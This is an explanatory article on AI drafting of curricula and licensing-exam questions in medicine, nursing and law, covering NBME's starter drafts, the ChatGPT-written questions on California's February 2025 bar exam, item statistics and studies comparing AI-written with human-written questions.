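# Risks of AI agents designing curricula and assessments for licensed health professions

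## How are health professionals taught, tested and licensed?

Medicine, nursing, pharmacy and similar occupations are licensed professions, which means a person may practise them only with permission from a public authority. To earn that permission, a student completes an approved course and passes one or more exams. Until recently, teachers and practising clinicians wrote nearly all the material for these courses and exams, from national lists of required skills to single multiple-choice questions. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now draft any of these documents, and systems known as AI agents can draft a linked set of them with little human help. If a draft contains a clinical mistake, students could be taught and tested on it and later repeat it in practice.

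### From competency framework to licence

Training starts from a competency framework, the agreed list of what people must be able to do when they enter the profession. Each school turns that list into a curriculum, or full plan of study, and divides it into units. Staff write a module specification for each unit, which sets the learning outcomes, content, teaching and assessment. For example, a framework might require new doctors to manage medical emergencies. The specification for an emergency care unit would then list the particular conditions to cover, and the lecturer's slides would give particular drugs and doses.

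Candidates also take national exams. An exam body writes a blueprint, or test plan, which sets how much of the exam covers each topic and skill. Writers then produce the individual questions, called items. Each item has a stem (usually a short patient case and a question), a key (the answer marked correct) and distractors (the wrong options). Experts advise on the cut score, which is the mark needed to pass. Finally, a licensing authority reviews the applicant's exam result, degree and record of conduct, and decides whether to grant a licence.

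Responsibility for the licensing exam varies by profession. In the United States, doctors take the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), a non-profit exam body, co-sponsors it with the Federation of State Medical Boards, according to NBME's *Item Co-Creation*. American nurses take the NCLEX, which belongs to the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), an association of the boards that license nurses.

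The British system is newer and gives medical schools a larger role. In June 2021 the Council of the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, approved the schools' proposal to run a single knowledge test together as part of their final exams. That test is half of the Medical Licensing Assessment (MLA); the other half examines clinical and professional skills. The GMC requires every medical degree awarded from the academic year 2024/25 onwards to include both, with content drawn from its *MLA content map* (2025), whose current version applies to exams from September 2026. In that month the council renamed one entry, from polycystic ovary syndrome to polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome, the condition's new name. Even a change this small reaches students only after their school revises its modules.

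| Link | US medicine | US nursing | UK medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competency framework | National education bodies; each school adapts its own list | National education bodies and state rules | GMC, in *Outcomes for graduates* |
| Curriculum and module specifications | Medical school | Nursing school | Medical school |
| Approval of the school | Accrediting body, separate from the licensing boards | State board of nursing, often with a private accreditor as well | GMC |
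| Blueprint | USMLE programme | NCSBN | GMC's content map, plus a sampling grid that the schools manage jointly |
| Items | Volunteer committees working with NBME | Volunteer nurses working with NCSBN | Schools jointly for the knowledge test |
| Cut score | USMLE Management Committee | NCSBN's board of directors | Schools jointly for the knowledge test |
| Licence | State medical board | State board of nursing | GMC |

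Different institutions hold much of the authority in the table, but their people overlap. Medical school faculty serve on the American committees that write the USMLE. In Britain, the board that oversees the knowledge test includes representatives of the heads of all UK medical schools, according to the Medical Schools Council's *Developing the Applied Knowledge Test*. Separate groups under the board handle item writing, exam construction and the passing standard. Exams are therefore a less independent check on teaching than the table suggests, because a belief common among teachers is likely to be common among question writers too.

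### Approving a school and licensing a person

Accreditation is approval of a school or programme, while licensure is permission for one person to practise. They are easy to confuse because one body sometimes does both. The GMC, for example, decides which universities may award medical degrees (GMC, *Medical students*) and also puts individual doctors on the register. The MLA is part of licensure. Its stated purpose is to make sure that doctors seeking a licence have met a threshold for safe practice (GMC, *About the MLA content map*).

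American boards of nursing license nurses and approve the programmes that train them. *NCSBN's Updated Evidence-Based Quality Indicators of Nursing Education Programs* (Spector, 2026) lists 18 features that boards can look for when judging a programme. They include a faculty that is at least 35% full-time, direct patient care in at least half of the clinical experience, and fewer than three deans or directors in five years. These are sensible signs of a stable school, but none of them measures whether the teaching notes are clinically correct.

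Exam results also affect approval, but with a delay. Spector calls the NCLEX pass rate a lagging indicator because it falls only after the weak teaching has happened. Pass rates also shift in years when the exam changes. Becker's Hospital Review's *What's new to NCLEX?* reports that the rate among first-time, US-educated candidates for registered nursing rose from 79.9% in 2022 to 88.6% in 2023, the year NCSBN redesigned the test. Because the test changed, the rise is not a reliable measure of better teaching.

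### The life of an item

NBME (2026) trains more than 400 faculty members, physicians and other health professionals to write its questions. Suppose the USMLE blueprint calls for a question on anaphylaxis, a sudden and severe allergic reaction that affects the airway, breathing or circulation. An emergency physician on one of NBME's question-writing committees receives the assignment and writes a stem: "Minutes after eating peanuts, a 24-year-old woman has hives, a wheeze and low blood pressure. Which drug should she receive first?" The key is adrenaline (epinephrine in the US), injected into a muscle. The distractors are an oral antihistamine, a steroid and an inhaler.

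NBME staff edit the draft for style, and then the committee meets to review it, sometimes over several rounds. Members consider whether the question is relevant, clear and fair. The USMLE process has further layers. *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination*, an older account of the system, describes subject committees that write the items, interdisciplinary committees that support them, and a senior committee for each Step that approves the finished exam forms. The USMLE (2023) directory shows much the same structure, with writing committees for fields as narrow as pharmaceutical advertisements.

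After a committee approves an item, NBME pretests it by placing it, unscored, on a real exam among questions that count. Analysts can then see whether the item is unexpectedly hard or easy, and whether it separates candidates who know more from those who know less. Items with good data go into scored forms, which NBME assembles to be similar in difficulty. It also uses statistical methods to make scores comparable between forms and test dates. Committees periodically check that the item's content is still current and, as NBME's *Journey of an Item* records, eventually retire it.

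NCLEX items go through a similar process with panels of volunteer nurses, and NCSBN especially seeks volunteers who supervise newly licensed practical nurses. The exam's committee then approves items for scoring, according to NCSBN (2025). It also approves the proposed test plan, drawing on a practice analysis, which is a survey of what new nurses do at work.

Setting the pass mark also requires human judgement. In one common method, each panellist imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates, for each question, the chance that this person would choose the correct answer. Each panellist's estimates are added up, and the average total across the panel becomes the recommended pass mark. When the USMLE Management Committee last reviewed the passing standard for Step 1, it considered recommendations from panels of outside physicians and educators who met in September and October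 2024. It also considered surveys of licensing officials, faculty and examinees, trends in performance, and the precision of the scores. It left the standard unchanged.

Modules don't go through most of this. A school's own committee approves a specification and teaching begins, without an unscored trial on a national sample of students or an item-by-item review by outsiders.

### Facility and discrimination

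Two statistics summarise how candidates answered an item. Facility is the share of candidates who choose the key, from 0 to 1. Many papers call it difficulty, which is confusing because a high value means an easy item. The discrimination index is the share of high scorers who choose the key minus the share of low scorers who do.

Suppose a teacher ranks 100 students by total exam score and selects the top 27 and the bottom 27, an old convention that keeps the groups well apart in score without making them too small. On one item, 24 of the high scorers and 15 of the low scorers choose the correct answer.

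Facility in these groups = (24 + 15) / 54 = 39/54 = 0.72

Discrimination index = (24 − 15) / 27 = 9/27 = 0.33

So the item was fairly easy, and stronger students did better on it. The facility figure from the two groups is a quick estimate for the whole class, since it leaves out the 46 students in the middle. The discrimination index ranges from −1 to 1, with zero meaning that both groups did equally well and a negative value meaning that the weaker group did better. It is also unstable with groups this small. If three fewer high scorers had chosen the correct answer, it would have dropped to 0.22.

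Both formulas assume the answer key is correct. The index also depends on the rest of the exam, since total score determines who counts as a high scorer. It measures whether people who get one item right also tend to get the others right.

### A single prompt and an AI agent

A teacher who types "write five questions on anaphylaxis" into a chatbot gets one response from a language model and decides what to keep. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search or a file store, with little prompting between steps. A course leader might ask an agent for a two-week module on allergic emergencies with a final exam. The agent could search for guidelines, save a summary, and write learning outcomes from the summary, lecture notes from the outcomes and exam items from the notes. It could then check the items against the outcomes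 and revise any that do not match. The underlying model may be the same as the chatbot's, but each document the agent saves becomes the source for the next. A mistake in the summary can therefore carry through to everything after it, and the final check will not catch it because it only tests whether the items match the outcomes. The course leader may also see only the finished module, whereas the teacher reads each chatbot response as it arrives.

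### A module with the drugs in the wrong order

In a hypothetical but realistic error, the agent's module teaches students to give an antihistamine first for anaphylaxis, and adrenaline only if the patient does not improve. The order is wrong, even though both drugs have a place in treating allergic reactions and every dose in the notes could be right.

Resuscitation Council UK's *Emergency treatment of anaphylaxis* (2021) puts adrenaline first, injected into the outer thigh, with a second dose after five minutes if airway, breathing or circulation problems persist. It lists antihistamines as a third-line treatment, for skin symptoms once the patient is stable. More recent guidance also puts adrenaline first. Deakin, Benson Clarke and colleagues (2025) tell clinicians in *Special circumstances Guidelines* to inject adrenaline immediately, at the first suspicion of anaphylaxis. *Novelties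 in the pragmatic management of anaphylaxis in pediatric age*, a review that draws on European, American and worldwide guidance, treats the injection as the established first step.

The reason is that adrenaline tightens the widened blood vessels, opens the airways and reduces the release of the substances that drive the reaction, while an antihistamine relieves itching and hives but does not help with the features that can kill. Resuscitation Council UK acknowledges that no randomised trial in humans has tested adrenaline for anaphylaxis; the evidence for it comes from observational data, clinical experience and animal studies. The observational data link late adrenaline to longer reactions, low blood pressure and deaths. Early adrenaline does not always prevent death, since about a third of the people in the UK registry of deaths from food anaphylaxis had received a timely first dose.

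A reader could easily miss the module's mistake because it is close to correct advice. An oral antihistamine usually works for an allergic rash alone, as Resuscitation Council UK's *Guidance* explains, and the treatment changes only when airway, breathing or circulation problems appear. Many clinicians already get the order of treatment wrong. *Global trend of food‐induced anaphylaxis*, a review of international data, cites registries in Canada and Israel in which 44% of patients received antihistamines before reaching hospital, and reports that in some settings antihistamines or steroids still come before adrenaline. In Britain, adrenaline is not injected in at least half of all reactions. An agent that searches widely will find text reflecting these habits as well as the guidelines that advise against them.

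Once the module's summary gives the treatments in the wrong order, an exam item based on it will repeat the error. The case of the woman who ate peanuts stays the same, but the antihistamine becomes the correct answer and adrenaline becomes one of the wrong options. Students who learned the module then get the mark, while those who answer from the national guideline lose it.

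## Do licensing exams already use AI-drafted questions?

The faulty anaphylaxis question would affect one school's students, but a licensing exam affects every new practitioner who has to pass it. It therefore matters whether exam bodies let AI draft the questions.

In the United States, some of the physicians who write questions for the medical licensing exam now receive first drafts written by AI. No health licensing body appears to have published results for such questions on a scored exam. The fullest public record comes from law, where 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions on California's February 2025 bar exam came from ChatGPT.

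### From templates to starter drafts at NBME

NBME automated part of its question writing before chatbots were common. After a pilot in early 2020, it trained 38 experts from its committees in automated item generation, in which an expert models how the features of a case determine the right answer and software produces many questions from the model. For anaphylaxis, the expert might set the rule that breathing trouble after contact with a trigger calls for adrenaline, and let the software vary the trigger and the patient's age. The software makes no medical judgements. A mistake in the rule would affect every question built on it, but a reviewer could find the mistake by reading the rule once.

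NBME pretested the resulting questions on four of its Subject Exams, which medical schools give to students on clinical courses, and on a certifying exam for health and wellness coaches. None of these is part of the USMLE. NBME's *Leveraging technology to keep assessments up-to-date, relevant and flexible without sacrificing quality* reports that the new questions performed at least as well as traditionally written ones, but gives no figures. NBME has since built its own tool for the method and uses it for more of its exams.

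A language model works differently because it supplies the medical content as well as the wording. In 2024, NBME's *AI in Assessment* described the organisation's work on AI-assisted questions as still in its early stages. It also explained that clinical exams are a hard case because their questions have to be medically correct and language models sometimes invent facts. Some language tests already use AI-generated reading passages, but those passages can be fiction.

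Exploratory studies followed. *Towards Reliable Generation of Clinical Chart Items* (Li, Rezayi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to draft questions built around a patient's chart. In *Toward Automated Evaluation of AI-Generated Item Drafts in Clinical Assessment* (Afrin, Ha and colleagues, 2025), physicians judged how useful 512 GPT-4 drafts were as starting points. The paper also reviewed five earlier studies of AI-written medical questions and found that none had evaluated the questions in a live exam.

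By 2026, some USMLE question writers had worked with AI drafts. In NBME's *2025/2026 Annual Transparency Report*, Heather MacNew, a physician who co-chairs the USMLE Acute Care Committee, says that many of the AI-generated "starter" questions her committee reviewed helped speed up the first draft. Writers then had more time to improve the clinical reasoning and strengthen the distractors. She finds it easier to write from scratch when a question requires several layers of decisions. By that account, a starter draft might be adequate for a question on the first drug for anaphylaxis, but it would be less useful for one about a patient who has not improved after two injections, where the candidate must reconsider the diagnosis and then choose the next treatment.

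NBME calls this work research, but the committee involved writes questions for a real licensing exam. The report therefore shows that USMLE question writers have worked with AI drafts and found many of them useful. It does not give the number of drafts, the share that the committee rejected, or whether any question that began as an AI draft has counted toward a score. The Acute Care Committee is also only one of 38 USMLE committees and working groups. NBME says that trained experts write and vet every question before the usual quality checks. If so, a question that began as an AI draft would face the same pretest as any other.

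Kimberly Swygert, NBME's director of test development innovations, co-chairs a subcommittee on responsible use of AI at the Association of Test Publishers, a trade body. She argues that organisations should be clear about how they use AI, where they rely on human judgement and who is accountable. NBME's own disclosure only partly meets that standard, because it explains the role of the experts but gives no figures.

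### Nursing, pharmacy and dentistry

The public record suggests that people draft the NCLEX's questions. The exam committee's annual report, in NCSBN (2026), describes panels writing and reviewing the new items and does not mention AI drafting. In the year to March 2026, 58 writers produced 2,022 items for the registered nurse exam, or about 35 each. In 2016–17, years before ChatGPT, 49 writers produced 2,250, or about 46 each. AI drafting might raise output per writer, but these figures show no rise. A panellist could still have used a chatbot privately.

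NCSBN follows developments in AI for testing. Its exam staff gave two presentations at the first Artificial Intelligence in Measurement and Education Conference and take part in working groups with the Association of Test Publishers. It does not appear to have published a policy that permits or forbids using AI to draft questions.

Any AI-drafted item would still have to pass pretesting. In 2025, NCSBN tried out 2,502 new items for the registered nurse exam on an average of 905 candidates each. Statistical checks flagged 217 of them, about 9%, so trained panels also produce doubtful questions.

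Pharmacy and dental licensing boards do not appear to have published anything comparable. That is weak evidence that they don't use AI, because California's bar regulator did not disclose its ChatGPT-drafted questions until after candidates had taken the exam.

### A vendor's account of faster drafting

Inteleos, a non-profit, runs certification exams for sonographers and physicians. Certification is separate from a licence, but Inteleos also relies on volunteer experts to write its questions. The published results come from a case study by Surpass, which sells the drafting tool.

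In April 2025, 95 experts joined a video call, learned to use the tool and split into 16 groups by specialty. They drafted 321 questions in about 90 minutes, or roughly 27 minutes of expert time per draft. This is well above the 10 to 15 minutes that Inteleos estimates for normal use, perhaps because the experts were new to the tool and working in groups. Inteleos says drafting a question the traditional way takes 45 to 60 minutes, but its estimate of the time saved rests on anecdotal reports. The tool also cited inaccurate references, so experts lost some of the saved time looking for other sources to confirm the content.

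Across 2025, Inteleos accepted 59.5% of 966 AI-assisted questions and 51.7% of 4,558 others. The acceptance rate was higher for AI-assisted questions in both the sonographers' exams (57.6% against 48.7%) and the physicians' exams (76.2% against 60.3%). This is encouraging, but Inteleos did not assign writers to the tool at random. After the workshop, it trained experts who wanted to use the tool, and they may have been more motivated or chosen easier topics. Acceptance also reflects only a panel's opinion, and Inteleos had not yet evaluated how the questions performed with candidates.

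### ChatGPT on the California bar exam

The State Bar of California licenses the state's lawyers. For years, its bar exam used multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit that may spend up to three years developing them. NCBE does not normally allow remote exams, and the State Bar wanted to offer one, mainly to save money. In August 2024 it hired Kaplan, a test preparation company, to write new questions for an exam six months away.

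The California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) explains how ChatGPT came to be used. Staff had planned to fill part of the exam with questions written for first-year law students. In October they realised that these questions did not cover some required topics, and they assumed Kaplan had no time to write more. They turned to ACS Ventures, the consultancy that analysed the exam's statistics. ACS was already supplying 14 AI-drafted questions for a trial exam in November.

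The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, a petition from April 2025, describes how ACS used ChatGPT to draft exam questions. Staff listed the missing topics, and ACS wrote prompts for them. ACS edited the results into a standard structure but did not check them for accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers. Kaplan's contract had required that people write every question and that Kaplan disclose any use of AI. The ACS contract had no such terms because it covered statistical services and general advice, not question writing.

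Later reviewers were supposed to supply the missing checks. Panels of law school staff and recently licensed lawyers assessed the questions without knowing who had written them. Then a single expert reviewed the questions in all seven legal subjects, a job for which NCBE uses 14 people. Because time was short, his main review left out 23 questions. Twelve days before the exam, he went through all 200, only 35 of which the State Bar had pretested. He found minor faults in 60 and doubted the legal accuracy of six. The State Bar changed none of the questions because it had already printed and uploaded them.

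### How the questions performed

After the exam, ACS calculated statistics for each question, including the share of test takers who answered it correctly and how well it distinguished stronger test takers from weaker ones. The table combines counts from the California State Auditor and the State Bar of California.

| | ACS, using ChatGPT | Kaplan | First-year law exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
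| Statistical problems | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Suspected legal errors | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Left out of scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Scored | 23 | 100 | 48 |

Nearly half of the ChatGPT questions had statistical problems, about three times the rate in the other two groups. On six of them, weaker candidates did better than stronger ones. On one criminal law question, 34% of candidates chose the answer marked correct and 50% chose another option. Such a pattern can mean that the marked answer is wrong, the wording misleads people who know the law well, or the question tests something other than what its writer intended. The State Bar excluded all six questions from the scores.

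In the State Bar's petition, the remaining ChatGPT questions looked similar to the rest. Their average discrimination was 0.18, compared with 0.21 for Kaplan's questions and 0.19 for those from the first-year exam. But these averages cover only the questions the State Bar scored after dropping the worst ones. With every question included, the petition's figures give an average of about 0.13 for the ChatGPT questions and about 0.18 for each of the other groups.

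Twenty-nine ChatGPT questions is a small sample, and the two groups of questions differed in other ways. Half of the ChatGPT questions were on criminal law, because many of the gaps were there. Kaplan's lawyers had also edited their own questions through several rounds before submitting them, and they revised some again after the panels' comments. No lawyer had checked the ChatGPT drafts before the panels saw them, so the comparison is weaker evidence about a system like NBME's, in which a physician reworks each draft first. The sample favoured ChatGPT in one respect, since 11 of its 29 questions were chosen because they did well in the November trial.

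The results on legal accuracy were different, as none of the six questions that the expert doubted came from ChatGPT. One of the six, a Kaplan question on criminal law, had a discrimination of 0.20, twice the minimum target, and 90% of candidates chose the answer marked correct. A question can evidently separate strong candidates from weak ones even when an expert doubts its accuracy. ChatGPT's result is only mildly reassuring, however, because it depends on one expert who read 200 questions across seven subjects under time pressure.

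The earlier reviews did not reliably predict which questions would fail. The auditor found that the panels had raised concerns about 17 of the 29 questions that the State Bar eventually left out. The expert's first review had covered 25 of the 29, and he had approved all 25 after making his revisions.

### Disclosure and aftermath

The admissions office did not tell the State Bar's executive director or governing board that it was using AI, and the auditor found nobody still at the organisation who knew who had made the decision. The public learned of it in April 2025, two months after the exam, from a news release about adjusting candidates' scores. The Daily Journal reported that the paragraph about AI came near the end of the release. The California Supreme Court, which has the final say on admitting lawyers, had not known either. Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to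 Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025) reported that the justices asked the State Bar to explain how and why it had used AI.

The State Bar replied in its petition. On 2 May the court approved the scoring but said it "remains concerned over the process used to draft those questions", according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025). The court also ordered the State Bar to go back to NCBE's multiple-choice questions for the July exam.

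The February pass rate rose from about 36% to about 65% after the scoring adjustments. These were a remedy for the testing software's repeated freezes and crashes, not for the ChatGPT questions.

The California State Auditor criticized the rushed schedule, the thin review and the lack of oversight. ACS had drafted questions, run the review panels and then advised on which questions to score, which created at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. The auditor did not object to AI drafting in itself, and in October 2024 the court had recommended that the State Bar look at new technologies, including AI, that might make testing more reliable and cheaper.

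Since November 2025, State Bar staff have needed the board's approval before using AI to draft exam questions. The State Bar has also approved a plan to recruit three experts for each subject. In its response to the audit, the State Bar of California (2026) accepted all the recommendations but disputed some of the findings. It has asked the court to adopt NCBE's new national exam from July 2028, which would leave it far fewer questions to write.

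Because the case involved so little pretesting, it is a poor guide to what would happen on the USMLE or the NCLEX. It more closely resembles a medical school's own end-of-module exam.

### When candidates have the same model

Licensing exams depend on secrecy because candidates who have seen a question before may get it right just by remembering the answer. If an exam body reuses that question, the scores will be misleading. Exam bodies have mostly worried about theft. NCSBN, for example, employs two security firms to search websites and discussion forums for leaked NCLEX material.

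AI drafting adds a risk that candidates will see near-copies of exam questions in advance, even without a leak. The California State Bar outlined its exam topics so that candidates could prepare, and ACS prompted ChatGPT for questions on the same kind of topics. A candidate with an outline and a ChatGPT account had much the same materials as the drafter, and might get nearly the same question by asking for one on the same narrow topic.

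Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge (2025), in *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, tested how closely an outsider's AI-drafted questions could match those an exam body would draft with AI. They took four clinical activities from the exam blueprint of the American Board of Family Medicine, which certifies family doctors. They imitated an outsider by giving three models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) only public descriptions of what doctors should be able to do. They imitated the exam body by giving GPT-4o confidential blueprints, writing guidelines and sample questions as well. The two approaches produced 160 questions in total.

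The researchers then used two language models trained on biomedical text to turn the wording of each question into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have similar vectors. They compared pairs of vectors **a** and **b** using cosine similarity:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the size of each list. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common.

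Questions from the same approach closely resembled one another, while the outsider's questions were less similar to the exam body's overall, so the confidential material did make a difference. But for some narrow topics, including viral pneumonia and high blood pressure, the similarity between the two sets passed 0.65, the researchers' warning threshold. There are a limited number of ways to write a short case about a common illness, and models trained on similar text may well use the same ones.

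The result is a reason for caution, but it does not measure how much a candidate would gain. Two questions about high blood pressure will share many words even if they test different decisions, so a score above 0.65 does not mean one gives away the answer to the other. Wang and colleagues also compared AI-written questions with other AI-written questions. A stronger test would be to give candidates AI-generated practice questions and check whether their scores rose more on AI-drafted exam items than on human-written ones.

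Wang and colleagues recommend that exam bodies keep practice questions strictly separate from scored ones and routinely check new items for similarity. They also recommend that people start each question and use AI to assist afterwards. NBME's starter drafts reverse that order, since the model drafts the case and the physician then improves it. Heavy editing may remove most of the resemblance between these questions and those a candidate could generate at home, but NBME has not published a comparison.

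## How do AI systems write exam questions, and how good are they?

Some AI software drafts exam questions by filling in an expert's template. Other systems answer a single request, work from retrieved guidelines, or pass a draft between several AI agents. These four methods tend to produce different mistakes.

In tests with students, AI-written questions are usually somewhat easier than human-written ones and often separate strong students from weak ones less well, though two trials found almost no difference. Fewer studies have measured clinical accuracy. Physicians found fault with 36% of one set of questions from 2023, while dental experts found no wrong answer keys among 30 questions from July 2026. This evidence all concerns individual questions, not whole exams or courses.

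### What can be wrong with a question

The earlier question about the woman who ate peanuts can go wrong in at least seven ways.

| Fault | How it might look in the anaphylaxis question |
|---|---|
| Invented fact | The explanation cites a guideline that does not exist |
| Outdated guidance | The key follows advice that a newer guideline has replaced |
| Two defensible answers | The stem asks what to do first, and the options include both calling for help and injecting adrenaline |
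| No right answer | The only adrenaline option gives ten times the correct dose |
| Wrong key | The answer marked correct is the antihistamine |
| Weak distractors | One option is an antifungal cream, which nobody chooses |
| Clue in the wording | The correct option is much longer than the others |

Clues and weak distractors (the wrong answer options) let students who don't know the treatment get the mark, even if the question is medically accurate. Researchers usually call a distractor non-functioning if fewer than 5% of candidates choose it.

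### Templates filled by rule

Before chatbots were common, NBME generated exam questions from templates written by experts. Each template is a case with gaps and a list of what can fill each gap. An anaphylaxis template with five triggers, four breathing problems and three ages yields 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 questions.

The software cannot invent a drug or guideline because it uses only what the expert entered. Its mistakes come from the template, so if the guidance changes, all 60 questions go out of date. Unless the expert rules them out, some combinations may make no sense, such as a patient who falls ill minutes after eating a bee sting. The questions also resemble one another, so a candidate who has seen one may recognise the rest.

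Writing a good template takes time, and a language model can help with that too. *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* (Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli, 2026) describes a hybrid method in which the model drafts the template and an expert supervises. In one small demonstration, templates for paediatric questions took 10 minutes.

### A single prompt

A language model can also write the whole question at once, using what it learned in training. For their trial, Knight and colleagues asked Microsoft Copilot, "can you write me 20 MCQs with answers on common paediatics topics". They specified the level of a fourth-year medical student and gave it no reference material. Because the model often repeated itself, they then asked for more questions on particular topics until they had 120.

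This method is quick, but the model can make almost any mistake in the table. It has no document to check a dose against, and it may repeat outdated advice that was common in its training data. *Prompt engineering for single-best-answer multiple-choice questions in licensing examinations* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, reports that prompts without examples often lead to implausible distractors, ambiguity and inconsistent ordering of the options. It suggests using such prompts only for first ideas, and using software to check for two common clues to the answer: a correct option that is longer than the others, and a key that keeps falling in the same position.

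Adding three to five good sample questions to the prompt helps the model copy the format of a given exam, but it improves the distractors (the wrong answer options) less. A good distractor reflects a mistake that students make, such as choosing an antihistamine for anaphylaxis. Teachers learn these mistakes by marking scripts, but the model has no record of what a particular class finds confusing.

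### Questions from retrieved guidelines

A developer can make a model less dependent on its training by giving it documents to work from. The usual technique, retrieval-augmented generation, splits guidelines into short passages and turns each into a vector, as Wang and colleagues did with exam questions. The system finds the passages closest to the requested topic and adds them to the prompt. For anaphylaxis, it might supply the paragraph that gives adrenaline as the first treatment, and the model would write a case based on that paragraph.

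Kim and colleagues recommend giving the system the exam blueprint in the same way, so that it writes, for example, 20% of its questions on internal medicine and 10% on paediatrics. In their proposed workflow, the system logs each source it retrieves, and an expert traces every factual statement in the question to an approved document.

When a model retrieves documents to write questions, its accuracy depends heavily on those documents. If they include an old guideline, the model can write an outdated question and cite a real source for it. Guidelines from the wrong country cause a similar problem. Kim and colleagues note that ChatGPT's answers to Peru's medical licensing exam sometimes included North American treatments that did not suit the local setting. They therefore advise using only nationally approved drug lists and guidelines.

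A model can still write a faulty question from the right guideline if it retrieves only part of the text. For example, if it retrieves the UK advice on antihistamines for skin symptoms without the paragraph on adrenaline, it could easily mark the wrong answer as correct.

A recent cardiology project added several automatic checks. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes 160 questions that Qwen3-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, drafted on European heart guidelines. The questions were for testing AI systems, not students. Software checked whether each could be answered, whether its wording gave the answer away and whether its numbers matched the source. It also rejected near-duplicates using the Jaccard index, which measures how much two texts overlap:

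J = elements found in both texts / elements found in either text

The software scored how similar each question was to others, with identical texts scoring 1. It rejected a question if it scored above 0.45 against one about a different patient, or above 0.55 against one about the same patient. After all these checks, an experienced internist still corrected 40 of the 160 questions (25%).

### A chain of agents

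The fourth method divides the writing into steps. In its simplest form, one model completes every step in order. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with the topic, then writing the case, the question, the options and an explanation with sources, and finally asking the model to criticise its own work. Writing the case before the options makes the case less likely to reveal the answer.

More elaborate systems give the steps to separate agents. *LiveClin* (2026) uses a Generator and a Critic to write questions for testing medical AI. The Generator turns a case report, which is a doctor's account of one patient, into a series of multiple-choice questions that follow the patient's care. The Critic checks that the questions agree with the report, contain enough information to answer and require real reasoning. If it finds a fault, the Generator rewrites the entire series, which may fix the fault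 but can also change questions that were already sound.

Outside medicine, *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (2026) presents a system that writes questions for reading tests. Agents plan, draft, evaluate and format the questions, and fixed rules handle some of the work. A teacher can ask for questions that test recall, inference or understanding of a text's main idea.

A critic can catch a clumsy option or a case that gives away its diagnosis, but it is less useful when the source is wrong. The LiveClin Critic checks accuracy against the case report, so if a report described giving an antihistamine first, a question that copied the mistake would pass. A critic that relies on its own medical knowledge may make the same errors as the Generator, particularly if both use the same model.

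Evidence is mixed on whether extra agents improve medical questions. *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025) describes a system in which one model writes questions about medical images and another accepts or rejects them. Medical specialists found 14 of 15 accepted questions usable, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

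In a study with NBME staff, Li and colleagues compared a plain step-by-step prompt for GPT-4 with a longer chain of steps. In the longer chain, the model altered the original case so that the diagnosis changed. A second session of GPT-4, acting as a medical expert, then wrote background notes on both diagnoses, which the model used to rewrite the question. Two physicians agreed that 26% of the step-by-step questions and 24% of those from the longer chain needed only minor changes. They both considered 79% of the step-by-step drafts useful starting points, compared with 53% from the longer chain. The extra steps made the questions less like their source material, which matters for exam security, but didn't make them better. Because GPT-4 also wrote the background notes, they were not an independent check on the medical content.

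### The AHEAD trial

*Psychometric Performance and Student Perceptions of AI- versus Human-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* reports the largest randomised comparison, the AHEAD trial. The trial randomly assigned 258 first-year medical students to a mock exam written by AI (127 students) or by humans (131 students). Each exam had 112 questions on the same learning objectives, and the students did not know which version they had.

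The human question writers were second-year students who had passed the course a year earlier, although the abstract describes them as senior medical students. The people operating the AI were classmates with the same experience. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how AI compares with faculty.

For the AI exam, the student gave ChatGPT a learning objective and a topic and reviewed the question it wrote. Next, the student pasted the question into Google's Gemini, asked whether it was correct and followed up with "Are you sure?" If the two models disagreed or the student saw a problem, the student started again. Students could change their prompts but not edit the questions. For the human-written exam, a teammate tried each question without seeing the answer key and suggested changes.

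An AI question took 4.2 minutes on average, compared with 19.6 minutes for a human one. The abstract describes this as a 5.6-fold gain, but the ratio of the two averages is lower:

19.6 / 4.2 = 4.7

This is probably because the researchers calculated a separate ratio for each learning objective and then averaged the ratios. Suppose people need 20 minutes for each of two questions, while the AI method needs 2 minutes for one and 6 for the other. The separate ratios are 10 and 3.3, which average 6.7, but the total time falls from 40 minutes to 8, a factor of only five. The 4.7 figure is more useful for a school planning staff time.

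The human questions separated stronger from weaker students better, with a mean discrimination index of 0.25 against 0.19. Average scores were close, at 73.4% on the human exam and 71.0% on the AI exam, and the difference could have been due to chance. Students rated the human exam about half a point higher on a ten-point scale for four of nine measures, including how well it helped them find gaps in their knowledge, although the abstract describes their opinions of the two exams as comparable.

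For a practice exam, writing questions in a quarter of the time may justify slightly lower quality. It is harder to tell whether the medical content was correct, because second-year students and a second AI model checked the questions, and none of the trial's main outcomes was an expert count of wrong answer keys.

### Comparisons with specialists' questions

Several smaller studies used questions written by practising clinicians. In the paediatric trial, an examiner chose 25 of Copilot's 120 questions for their accuracy, relevance and range of topics, but not for how well they were written. A paediatrician then checked the answers. A consultant paediatrician wrote another 25 questions, which were not formally peer reviewed. In October 2024, 159 fourth-year students in Australia took a voluntary online exam containing all 50 questions.

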